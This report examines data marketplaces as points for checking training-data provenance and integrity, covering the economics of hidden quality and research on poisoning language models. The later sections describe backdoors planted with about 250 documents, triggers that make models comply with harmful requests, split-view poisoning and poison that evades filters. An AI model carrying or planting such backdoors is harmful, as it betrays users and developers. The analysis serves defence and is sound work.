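# Data Marketplaces as a Point of Control for the Provenance and Integrity of Training Data

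## What is a data marketplace, and what can go wrong with the data it sells?

A data marketplace is an intermediary through which users get datasets, or the labour to make them, from suppliers, whether or not money changes hands. Examples include a free website where researchers post files, a company that hires people to label photographs, and an exchange that operates with a city government's approval. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use data marketplaces to get training data, the examples from which a model learns. The marketplace's operator, or broker, can set entry rules, inspect the data, withhold payment and remove listings.

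*A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for online venues where people buy and sell data products. The wider sense is better for discussing bad data, because a corrupted file does the same damage to a model whether the developer bought it or downloaded it for free.

The paid part of the trade has grown as developers run short of fresh public text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, recorded 78 deals, including a licence from the publisher News Corp to OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years. They relied on announcements, company filings and press reports because most transactions stay private. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the leading AI laboratories have not explicitly confirmed that they buy from companies that collect and resell datasets, though there are allegations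 and some preliminary evidence that they do. Outsiders therefore have no reliable figure for the share of training data that passes through a marketplace.

### One dataset, from maker to model

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes better code, and buys 10,000 programming questions with worked answers.

Contractors produce the data. One of them, a programmer working at home, writes a question and an answer and submits both through a web form. She knows whether she worked out the answer herself or pasted it from a chatbot, but nobody who handles the data later will have seen which she did. A second contractor labels the answer correct or incorrect. He can mislabel it but cannot change her text.

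Both work for a data vendor, a company that sells data in its own name and often recruits contractors to make the items. The vendor's staff see every submission, the account that sent it and how long the work took. They can also drop items, rewrite them or pad out the set if it falls short. They then pack the items into one file, write a description and list the product on an exchange. If the exchange stores the file, its broker can open it, but whether anyone does depends on policy. The broker knows the vendor and can take the listing down, but knows nothing about the contractors.

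The buyer sees least at this point. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 16,147 listings from nine marketplaces for *DaDaDa*, but obtained public samples for only 255, all on one platform. The listings had titles and descriptions, but sellers stated the number of records or the file size much less consistently. Sellers have a sound reason for showing so little, since anyone who can examine a dataset can also copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox.

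Once the developer has paid, its engineers can see and change every line, but they cannot see how the lines were written. They filter the file, remove duplicates, mix it with other collections and start the training run. After training, the data is even harder to trace. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and only 7.1% of them declared a training dataset in their metadata.

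Real chains are messier than this one. Developers build datasets from other datasets, mostly without recording it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 2,406 datasets and could link only 68 of them to another dataset upstream or downstream. A labelling error can spread from one collection into several, and a developer who finds it may be unable to trace it to its source. Chains also loop. The chatbot in the contractor's browser may well be an earlier product of the developer that ends up buying her answers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charted relationships among about 9,700 organisations and treats them as a network, partly because the same company can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in the next.

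### Five kinds of intermediary

Brokers differ in how much of such a chain they can see. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) groups the labelling company Scale AI, the image library Shutterstock and AWS Data Exchange together as data vendors. This category works for mapping who supplies whom, but it is too broad for catching faults.

Hugging Face is an open repository. Uploaders choose the files and write the documentation, and they can replace either later. Hugging Face stores the public files, so it can scan them, attach warnings and take them down. But it plays no part in making the data, and because downloads are free, it has no payment to withhold from uploaders.

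A labelling company such as Scale AI sees far more than a repository does. It assigns the tasks, collects the answers and pays the workers, and its fee covers coordination, quality assurance and liability. Unlike a repository, it can time the work, give the same item to two people, or refuse to pay for a bad batch. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write new material for AI laboratories, is in a similar position. But neither company can easily see what a worker has open on a second computer.

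Content-licensing platforms sell access to material that people made for other reasons. Reddit, for example, licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. Reddit's staff can see which account wrote a post, when, and what else that account has posted, while a buyer may receive only the text. The staff also decide what to deliver, but they did not commission the posts and do not vouch for their truth.

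Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched AWS Data Exchange, a commercial data marketplace, in 2019. Rijo (2026), in *Data marketplace*, describes the usual division of labour on such platforms: a provider publishes a listing, a consumer accepts the terms, and an operator runs the catalogue, enforces policies and in most cases collects the money. The operator controls access and payment but leaves the content to the provider. The AWS user guide makes providers responsible for ensuring that the data are correct before publication. For some products the operator does not store the data, because the consumer's queries go to the provider's own systems.

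The Shanghai Data Exchange is a state-run broker with government authority behind it. The Shanghai Municipal Economy and Information Technology Commission's *Interim Procedures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Data Trading Venues* (2023), valid until April 2025, required municipal approval to organise data trading in the city's venues. A venue had to register and list products and keep each trade traceable from registration to delivery, while outside firms could offer evaluations of data quality. Law.asia's *Data trading powers up with Shanghai debut* describes two reviews of each listing, first by a law firm and then by the exchange, but both assess legal compliance. Such a broker can shut a seller out of an official market. However, like AWS, it receives the data as a finished product, and a trade record that starts at registration doesn't show how the data was made. The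 broker's role may still grow, since Cheng (2026), in *China to boost AI-focused data trading*, reports national guidelines that support exchanges in matching buyers with sellers and aim to expand the trade in datasets for AI.

### Provenance and integrity

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made or changed them, and how. Data have integrity if they match their description and have not been corrupted, by accident or on purpose. People often confuse the two, and a small example shows the difference.

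Suppose an anonymous account with no history posts a file of 100 programming answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and every mark is right. The file has integrity without provenance, although a buyer could learn this only by checking all 100 answers. Now suppose the file instead comes with a signed, accurate log of the programmer, the reviewer, the dates and every edit, but the reviewer misread the instructions and marked 30 wrong answers as correct. This file has full provenance and no integrity. The log would not have exposed the mistake, but once someone finds it, they can use the log to identify whose other work needs checking.

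Security engineers often use "integrity" more narrowly, to mean that nobody has altered a file since a given moment. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The file with 30 wrong marks would still pass this check.

### Poisoning, mislabelling and undisclosed synthetic data

The coding dataset can have three faults, which differ in the intent behind them and in how they can be detected. A hypothetical perfect inspector has unlimited time and expertise and can read every item, but has only the delivered file.

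Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples with hostile intent, to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoner among the contractors might submit 200 answers that all use one obscure software library in a subtly insecure way. A model trained on them could write safe code in general but unsafe code whenever a request mentions that library. This kind of behaviour, which appears only when a particular trigger is present, is called a backdoor. Each of the 200 answers may run without error and do what its question asked, so checking items one at a time for mistakes is not enough. The inspector also has to notice the pattern across items and predict how it will affect the trained model.

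Mislabelling is a mismatch between an item and its label, such as a broken program marked "correct". It is usually unintentional. Workers hurry, instructions are vague, or the task is beyond the person doing it. Some workers dishonestly guess to get through more tasks, but they do it for the pay, not to influence the model. Flipping the same labels to steer the model is poisoning, even though the two files might be identical. To catch mislabelling, an inspector needs the right answer for each item. This is easy enough when the label records whether a program runs or crashes. When it records which of two explanations is clearer, there may be no right answer, and the inspector can only offer another opinion.

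Undisclosed synthetic data are data that a model generated or a program fabricated, but that someone supplies as human work or real observation. The fault lies in the description, since developers increasingly use synthetic data on purpose and the same data would be a legitimate product if labeled honestly. The motive is typically money, because a contractor can collect a specialist's fee for answers that a chatbot wrote in seconds. A vendor further along the supply chain may pass the data on in good faith. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) distinguishes synthetic data that a developer includes deliberately, for instance to mask private records, from synthetic data included by accident when someone scrapes AI-written articles from the web.

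In this case, the inspector must determine how an item was made, but the item may carry no sign of it. If a person and a chatbot write the same ten-line function, even a perfect inspector cannot tell which is which without a record from outside the file.

A file can also have several of these faults at once. A contractor who pastes in chatbot answers will submit some wrong ones, and a poisoner can generate examples by machine. A file that passes a check for one fault may still have the others.

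### What a control point needs

A control point is a stage through which data pass and at which someone can inspect, refuse or trace them. Legal scholars have a close relative of the idea in gatekeeper liability, which Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, take from work that Reinier Kraakman published in 1986. The law puts duties on intermediaries who sit at a chokepoint and can screen out misconduct more reliably than direct regulation can. A marketplace looks like a natural candidate. To serve as a control point against bad training data, though, it has to meet four conditions:

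1. The data pass through it.
2. The fault can be detected there.
3. The operator has reason to act.
4. The data cannot be changed afterwards.

A broker can keep bad data out only if it handles the data, can detect problems, has an incentive to look for them, and later tampering can be detected. None of these conditions holds automatically, and each needs its own evidence. Trading volumes and the reach of the law show how much data a broker handles. Trials of poison detectors, labelling checks and tests for AI-written text help show whether it can detect problems. Fees, payment rules and liability determine whether it has an incentive to look. Signatures and version records can reveal later tampering.

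There is reason to doubt that most data pass through any organised market. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the trade as mainly one buyer and one seller negotiating case by case. Even in China, where the state promotes official exchanges, only about 20% of data transactions in 2024 went through the exchanges or appeared on their registers, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). That figure includes registered trades, and registering a trade with an exchange does not mean delivering the data through it.

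Which brokers can detect a fault depends on the kind of fault. A labelling company might notice that a contractor produced a careful 400-word explanation in nine seconds. An exchange that later receives the answer can't notice this, because the record no longer includes the time taken. A wrong label, however, stays in the file, so anyone with the skill to solve the problem can find it at any later stage.

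Even a broker who can find faults in the data needs a reason to look for them. Inspection costs money, and a broker who earns a fee on each sale loses income by removing a listing. But customers may leave if they discover that they bought bad data, and the law may penalize the broker for selling it.

The ban on later changes is the easiest condition to overlook. On AWS Data Exchange, whether it is met depends on how the data is delivered. A seller who delivers files must first finalise the revision, AWS's term for a published version, which makes it read-only. The seller can later withdraw buyers' access to the revision but cannot alter its contents, so a file that a buyer has checked stays the same. The exchange also offers live access, and AWS's documentation still listed both forms in July 2026. With live access, the buyer queries the seller's database, reads from the seller's storage,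 or sends requests that the exchange forwards to the seller's server. The seller can change the returned data at any time, as a weather feed requires, so a clean inspection result covers only the data returned on the day of the inspection.

Web-scale datasets have a worse form of the same weakness, because the compiler often publishes only a list of links, and the content stays on thousands of other people's sites. An attacker can wait for one of those web addresses to expire, register it, and replace the old page with new material. The next developer to download the dataset gets the attacker's version, even though the list has not changed. Sheh and Geappen, following Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, call this split-view poisoning.

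## Why would a seller disclose a fault, and why would a broker look for one?

A vendor that learns that a chatbot wrote part of its dataset can tell buyers and accept a lower price, or it can keep quiet. The choice depends on how likely buyers are to find out and what the vendor would then lose. Economists worked out much of this reasoning long before anyone sold training data, starting with studies of the used-car market.

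### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. Suppose five vendors offer coding datasets. Better data cost more to make, so the vendors' minimum prices are $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. Each dataset is worth 20% more to a buyer than its minimum price, so all five sales would benefit both sides.

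But the buyer can't tell the datasets apart, so they offer what an average one is worth to them, $72,000. The two best vendors leave. The remaining three datasets are worth only $48,000 on average to the buyer, so the $60,000 vendor leaves too. The next offer is $36,000, which drives out the $40,000 vendor, and only the worst dataset is still for sale. Economists use the term adverse selection when bad goods drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. In Akerlof's example, quality ranges down to zero, and no car sells at any price even though buyers value every car 50% more than its owner does.

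The market does not always collapse. If the five minimum prices ran from $50,000 to $70,000 in equal steps, the average and the first offer would be the same as before, but no seller would leave. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) shows more generally that markets with the same average quality can deteriorate along different paths, and that the deterioration can stop early.

A shortage of sales is also weak evidence of adverse selection. Zhang and Zhu drew on more than 30 interviews in China's data economy and one author's four months at a research institute affiliated with the Shanghai Data Exchange. They found few completed sales of high-stakes data such as clinical records, but attributed much of this to sellers' fear of fines and personal blame. Buyers who couldn't verify quality relied on signals about the institution selling the data.

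Data also differ from used cars because a vendor decides how good the next batch will be, whereas a car's owner can only sell the car they have. If buyers pay the same regardless of quality, the vendor can stop hiring experts.

### Why buyers can't just look

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer cannot know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". This is Arrow's information paradox, an older and more general form of the verification paradox in AI data. Arrow suggested that buyers might judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. In Akerlof's model, that behaviour drives the better sellers out of the market.

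Sellers therefore show samples, if they show anything. *Try Before You Buy* (2020) surveyed 75 data marketplaces, and in almost all of them buyers had only a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022) also found a few sandboxes, controlled environments where buyers can work with the real data but not download it.

A sample is a poor test for rare faults, and the vendor usually chooses the sample. If a poisoner wrote 200 of the 10,000 answers in a coding dataset, even a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 36% of the time.

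Even an honest seller may prefer not to offer free samples. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models sellers who must commit to a number of samples before they know how well their data will suit a particular buyer. Poor samples can lose the sale, but good ones can also shrink it, because a buyer who trusts the data needs fewer items to reach the same accuracy. For any number of sellers, there are conditions under which none of them offers samples. Under any given conditions, though, adding enough competitors will push every seller to offer the maximum number.

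That result is encouraging, but it assumes that sellers cannot cherry-pick. The same difficulty affects the broader argument that sellers with good data will speak up because buyers should assume the worst of a silent seller. This argument works only for claims that a buyer can check, and a dishonest vendor can say "Experts wrote all of this" as easily as an honest one.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a labelling company pays a programmer *p* for each answer. Writing an honest answer takes time and effort she values at *c*, while pasting one from a chatbot takes time and effort she values at *s*. The company detects a pasted answer with probability *d*. If it does, it withholds the payment, and she suffers a further penalty *F*, such as the loss of future work.

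Honest work earns her *p − c*. Cheating earns *p − s − d(p + F)* on average, because she always bears the cost *s* but loses *p* and *F* only if the company catches her. Cheating therefore pays when:

*c − s > d(p + F)*

The left side is what she saves by cheating and the right side is what she can expect to lose. Take *p* = $50, *c* = $40 and *s* = $1, so that cheating saves $39. If the company can only withhold the $50, it has to catch 78% of pasted answers to make cheating unprofitable. If she would also lose $1,000 in future earnings, catching about 3.7% is enough.

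At a profit of $10 an answer, that $1,000 represents 100 future answers. If the company cut her pay to $41, the same 100 answers would be worth only $100 to her, and the company would have to check more, catching about 28% of cheats.

A severe penalty combined with a test that raises false alarms also drives away the honest programmers the company wants to keep. With *F* at $1,000, an honest programmer on the original pay would lose money on average if the company wrongly flagged just 1% of her answers.

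A vendor who knows of a fault can do a similar calculation. If honest labelling would cut the price of a dataset from $50,000 to $30,000, and the only risk is having to refund the buyer, the vendor can expect to earn more by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%.

Carelessness fits the same condition, with *s* as the cost of hurried work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models it this way, with an annotator who chooses how hard to work in response to the contract and the monitoring. Poisoning fits the condition badly, because a poisoner's reward comes from what the trained model later does and may be far larger than anything a marketplace can withhold.

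### New names

The 3.7% figure holds only if the programmer cannot come back. If she can open another account for $5, she loses only the payment and that $5, however valuable the old account was.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem in a repeated game between strangers who can change their names for free. Punishing known cheats fails because they return as newcomers. People can still cooperate if everyone treats newcomers badly for a while, even honest ones, so that changing names carries a penalty. The paper proves that no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation when players make occasional mistakes or a few are malicious.

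The table uses the programmer's original pay and costs.

| What she loses if caught, besides the payment | *F* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 78% |
| The price of a new account | $5 | 71% |
| Profit on 25 answers while a new account earns trust | $250 | 13% |
| Profit on 100 future answers, with no way back | $1,000 | 3.7% |

Entry fees also raise the cost of a new name, but they shut out honest people who can't afford them. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that gives each person one lifelong pseudonym per marketplace without revealing who they are.

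*Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi, 2026) simulates a data market in which 30% of sellers are fraudulent and buyers notice only 30% of the bad data they buy. With no third party, about 30% of purchases were bad and buyers lost money on average, yet 74% of them kept buying because most of the fraud went unnoticed. A certifier that verified identities, shared fraud records and checked data before sale cut the share of bad purchases to 0.1%. Without the identity checks, that share rose to 4.1% when every banned seller returned under a new name.

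These numbers show the direction of the effects but little about their size, because Mano and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to a real market. Their fraudulent sellers are also easy to catch because they cheat on every sale, while a real vendor can pad just one batch in ten. Two of the three authors have a stake in the subject. One works for the alliance promoting the certification scheme, and the other works for a company that runs a data marketplace.

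### What the broker gains by looking

Akerlof thought that merchants could profit from hidden quality. Someone who can recognise good cars and guarantee them can earn up to the difference between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept. A data broker could do the same, but only if it can judge the data and buyers believe its judgement.

Otherwise, whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much bad sales cost the broker. Suppose a broker takes 10% of each sale, its datasets sell for $50,000, and ten in every hundred listings are faulty. A check costs $2,000 and finds half the faults. Checking a hundred listings therefore costs $200,000 and removes five faulty ones. If each of those would have sold once, the broker also loses $25,000 in fees, bringing the cost to $45,000 per bad sale prevented. Checking is worthwhile only if a bad sale would cost the broker more than that in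 lost customers and legal claims. If buyers notice only 30% of faults, each noticed fault would have to cost the broker more than $150,000.

Inspection costs much less per prevented bad sale when a dataset is popular. If each file sold to 20 buyers, the cost would fall to $7,000, because one check protects all 20. This is the best economic argument for inspecting at the marketplace instead of leaving inspection to each buyer.

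Competition can make an exchange's checks stricter or looser. If buyers blame the whole exchange for one bad seller, the exchange has a reason to protect its reputation, and so do its honest sellers. But strict checks also take sellers time and money, and sellers can list elsewhere. In Mano and colleagues' simulation, honest sellers gained from certification only when it raised their price by more than the fee. Buyers who can't see the benefit of a check have little reason to pay extra for it.

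Liability would raise the cost of selling faulty data, but a rule that punished brokers only for faults they knew about would give them a reason not to check the data.

A labelling company has a better reason to check than an exchange does, at least at first, because each bad answer it rejects before paying the worker saves it $50. But if it discovers after delivering the batch that a contractor used a chatbot, it faces the same choice between a refund and silence as any other seller who knows of a fault.

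The people who made the data may have no reason to report problems either. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) argues that creators left out of a deal have no financial stake in data quality, and found that only six of 73 data deals mentioned sharing revenue with contributors. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found payments to original creators in seven of 24 major deals.

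Brokers have information that no single buyer has. *Data Market Platforms* (2020), a proposal for how such markets could work, notes that the operator knows the supply of and demand for datasets across the whole market. Zhang and colleagues write that sellers on AWS Data Exchange can get reports on product usage, buyers and payments, so the operator must hold these records for every seller. It could use them to notice that two supposedly unrelated sellers share a bank account, or to warn everyone who bought a file after one buyer complains.

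A broker could detect many more faults by pooling buyers' complaints. If each of 20 buyers independently has a 5% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But the broker benefits only if that buyer reports the fault, and an AI developer may not want to reveal what it trains on. *Data Market Platforms* similarly notes that a service leaks private information when it uses one buyer's purchases to advise another.

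### Faults that surface late or never

Most of the usual remedies for hidden quality depend on someone noticing the fault in time. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses one of them, escrow, as a way around Arrow's paradox. A third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer has checked the goods. If the escrow period is 30 days and the buyer discovers a backdoor after six months, the seller already has the money. Unless the buyer can recover it, *p* drops out of the seller's expected loss and leaves only *F*, which is zero for a seller who can change names for free.

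A warranty lasts longer and, as Akerlof noted, moves the risk from buyer to seller. But the buyer still has to show that the fault came from this dataset and not one of the many others in the training run, and the seller has to be solvent when the claim arrives. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) avoids the delay by testing at delivery. Sellers state a price and a quality level, and the buyer voids the contract if the winner's data fail a lenient statistical test of the claim. The paper proves that sellers have less incentive to exaggerate as the purchase gets larger. But it defines quality as how precisely the data let the buyer estimate some quantity, which a backdoor or the use of a chatbot to generate the data may not affect. There is also little evidence from real sales. Sun and colleagues report that theoretical pricing mechanisms for data remain unvalidated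 because real-world price benchmarks are lacking.

*Limits of Market Discipline* (Arbel, 2019) describes how a seller who cheats should lose business from other buyers through reputation, but argues that distortions weaken this effect in practice. Ratings come too early. A customer who rates a dataset in its first week can judge whether the files open and match the description. Customers may also withhold criticism. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay users seemed reluctant to leave negative feedback for fear of getting it in return.

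Certification can work before a fault surfaces, but it covers only what the certifier can check. Mano and colleagues say their scheme could certify who issued the data and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the content is correct. Sellers can also find it hard to leave a certifier. In the simulation, 68% of honest sellers stayed certified even when higher fees left them slightly worse off than with no scheme, because uncertified sellers sold almost nothing.

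Repeat dealing works better when faults are slow to appear, since a vendor that hopes to keep a customer for years still has something to lose if a fault appears after six months. The incentive weakens when a project is about to end, and contractors usually know when that is. It also has no effect on faults that stay hidden. If *d* is zero, a vendor gains by cheating whenever it saves any effort, however large the penalty.

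For those faults, the labelling company has to catch the cheating while the work is under way, which it could do by watching a random selection of sessions. If losing the job would cost the programmer $1,000, watching one session in 25 would be enough to deter her, provided she can't tell which sessions are watched and the observer always recognises a pasted answer.

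## Can a marketplace find poisoned data by inspecting it?

Losing payment may not deter a poisoner, so a broker usually has to find the poisoned data in the file. The difficulty depends first on how much poisoned data the file contains.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. For the attacks they tried, the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. Researchers had previously measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a very large collection is more text than most attackers could plant.

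Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training sets ran from 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and larger models generally got more text, as is normal practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. These documents taught a simple backdoor, in which the model writes normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase and then produces gibberish.

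The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Its effect was measured by how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise above 50 means visibly garbled output, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise ended above 200 at every size. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

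The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. The team then tried fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. This time the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When the team increased the clean data for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack still needed about the same number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. The team found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it fine-tuned through the company's public service.

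The threshold of 250 may not apply to every attack, because Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and a more complicated one might take more examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows. In their language-switching test, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. They also note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but that few people have studied how practical this would be.

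### The odds of drawing a bad document

Suppose a broker receives a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an inspector reads 1,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad document is:

*1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 22%*

To raise the chance to 95%, she has to read about 12,000. In a collection of 100 million documents with the same 250 bad ones, she has to read about 1.2 million. The sample is about 1.2% of the collection in both cases, because the number of bad documents stays the same while the collection grows. At two minutes a document, reading 12,000 takes 400 hours, and reading 1.2 million takes 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

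By the same arithmetic, poison is easier to find before vendors' files are mixed together. If all 250 poisoned items come from one vendor, in a file of 10,000 items, an inspector needs to read only about 120 of them. Once the buyer has mixed that file into a collection of 100 million, the inspector needs to read about 1.2 million. So a broker that sees each vendor's file separately has an advantage over the buyer's engineers, even if the engineers are better at spotting poison.

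These figures assume that the inspector recognises every bad document she reads. If she recognises one in five, she has to read about 60,000 of the million documents to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If she recognises one in a hundred, even reading all million gives her only a 92% chance.

Detection can be harder in practice, because one attacker will probably write all 250 documents the same way. An inspector who overlooks the first will overlook the rest, however many she reads. Souly and colleagues' documents would be easy to recognise, since each ended in hundreds of random tokens, but an answer that uses a software library in a subtly insecure way would be hard to recognise.

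False alarms add to the work. A sample of 12,000 documents contains three poisoned ones on average. An inspector who wrongly suspects one clean document in a thousand will flag about 12 clean ones as well, and someone has to investigate all 15.

A broker that filters every item automatically can stop an attack without catching every poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, a number with which the attack failed. But an attacker who expects such a filter can submit 500, and the filter would then have to remove 400 to leave the same 100.

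### What a filter can do with the file alone

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models (2026)* groups defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Those that act during training change how the model learns, so the buyer has to apply them. The other main methods differ in what they need and who can run them.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Who can run it |
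|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The file, and a word list or a model that acts as judge | Low for each item | Buyer, or a broker that holds the file |
| Outlier and clustering methods | The file, and a model that turns items into numbers | Low for each item | Buyer, or a broker that holds the file |
| Influence estimates | The file, the inside of a trained model, and examples of the bad behaviour | Grows with the number of items and of examples | Mostly the buyer |
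| Trial training and model tests | The file, a starting model, and a set of tests | A training run and many test answers | Buyer, or a broker if the dataset is small |

A content filter searches for unwanted content, such as banned phrases, insecure code or answers that don't match their questions. It works well on crude poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on an older backdoor dataset whose poisoned samples all contained a made-up word. One filter compared word frequencies with those in a normal dataset, and the other was a language model that reviewed the samples. Both caught every poisoned sample. The first flagged no clean samples, and the second flagged 6% of them, which turned out to be objectionable for other reasons.

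Outlier methods don't need a description of what poisoned data looks like. A model converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a program looks for items whose numbers are far from the rest. Clustering methods look for groups of items that are suspiciously similar. Both methods work only if the numbers capture a difference between the poisoned and clean data.

Inspection often fails to find poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning (2026)* tested several outlier methods and a language-model judge on 5,040 ordinary maths examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best one, an outlier method applied only to the answers, missed most of them. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.378, where a perfect detector would score 1. The poisoned examples were fluent,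 on topic and free of harmful content, so there was little for a filter to detect.

*TraceGuard (2026)* gives a more general reason for such failures: once defenders treat some feature as a sign of poison, an attacker can produce poison without it. A published filter is especially easy to evade, since the attacker can test data against it before uploading anything. *TraceGuard* also notes that the defender doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned. A rule that discards the most suspicious 5% of every file will throw away good data from honest vendors and may leave most of the poison in a heavily poisoned file. The paper proposes looking for properties that poison needs in order to work.

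The defender has an advantage, however, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first and the defender can then adapt, as Souly and colleagues observe. A repository or exchange that keeps its old files can scan them again whenever a better detector appears, and warn everyone who downloaded them.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Some data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would connect with the change. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model had been trained to write insecure code,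 a second model trained on its numbers gave objectionable answers to about 10% of neutral questions, and some of those answers called for crime or violence. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code or worked answers to school maths problems instead of numbers.

The researchers searched the filtered data for traces of the trait by hand, with a language-model judge, and by showing the data to a model in its prompt. None of these methods found it reliably. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation (2026)* concludes that an inspector has to use a model to detect the patterns, because people cannot see them.

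This matters to a broker even when nobody intends harm. A contractor who pastes in chatbot answers may pass on some of the chatbot's habits, even if every answer is correct.

However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only where the two models started from the same or closely matched base models, so data from an unrelated chatbot should carry much less risk. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In its experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the whole model was trained. A July 2026 reply on LessWrong, cited in *Subliminal Steering (2026)*, reports that the effect occurs at every add-on size, given enough data and the right learning rate. The dispute is about how often the effect occurs by accident.

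Draganov and colleagues showed that a deliberate attacker does not need matching models. Their poison made models more favourable towards a chosen subject: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. It worked across models from different developers and survived all 11 defences they applied to the data. One of the 11 was only a control that deleted a random tenth of the samples, but others were far stronger than anything a real broker could use. The researchers gave a judge model a full account of the attack, including the target and examples, and it caught only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned samples. No word-frequency filter or judge caught more than 6%.

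They also had another model paraphrase every answer in the dataset, which helped more than the paper's summary suggests. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked to name its favourite leader or place, for example, paraphrasing cut mentions of Stalin from 33% to 8% and of Reagan from 80% to 60%. Mentions of the United Kingdom fell only from 50% to 44%. A broker could not rely on paraphrasing, and few buyers would pay for expert answers that a machine had reworded.

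The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the training set, in contrast to Souly and colleagues' finding. Two sets that were each 40% poisoned worked about equally well, though one had 5,000 samples and the other 10,000. In most of the tests every sample was poisoned, and in the backdoor version half were. A vendor that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could reach those proportions, but one contractor among fifty could not. Mixing data from several vendors would dilute this kind of poison, but it would not protect against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

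Draganov and colleagues thought the samples looked harmless, but did not formally test human reviewers. They conclude that data filters still help against simpler attacks, but that developers should supplement them with records of where data came from and audits of the trained model.

### Training a model to test the data

A buyer can audit the model it was going to train anyway. A broker has no such model, but it could train one to check a fine-tuning dataset. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Data to Behavior* that fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter open model on their datasets took 28 to 42 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). That costs little compared with a $50,000 sale, but training a model from scratch on 260 billion tokens to check one supplier's web pages would be expensive.

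Wang and colleagues propose a quicker test that skips the training. It runs the dataset through an existing model, averages the internal signals that the items produce, and adds this average to the model's signals while it answers test questions. The test uses any shift in the answers to predict what training would do. It took about seven and a half minutes and worked on datasets in which a keyword search and a language-model judge had found nothing, including some that favoured pandas or Reagan. The test predicted a rate of 25.8% for mentions of pandas, which rose from 13.4% to 30% after real training.

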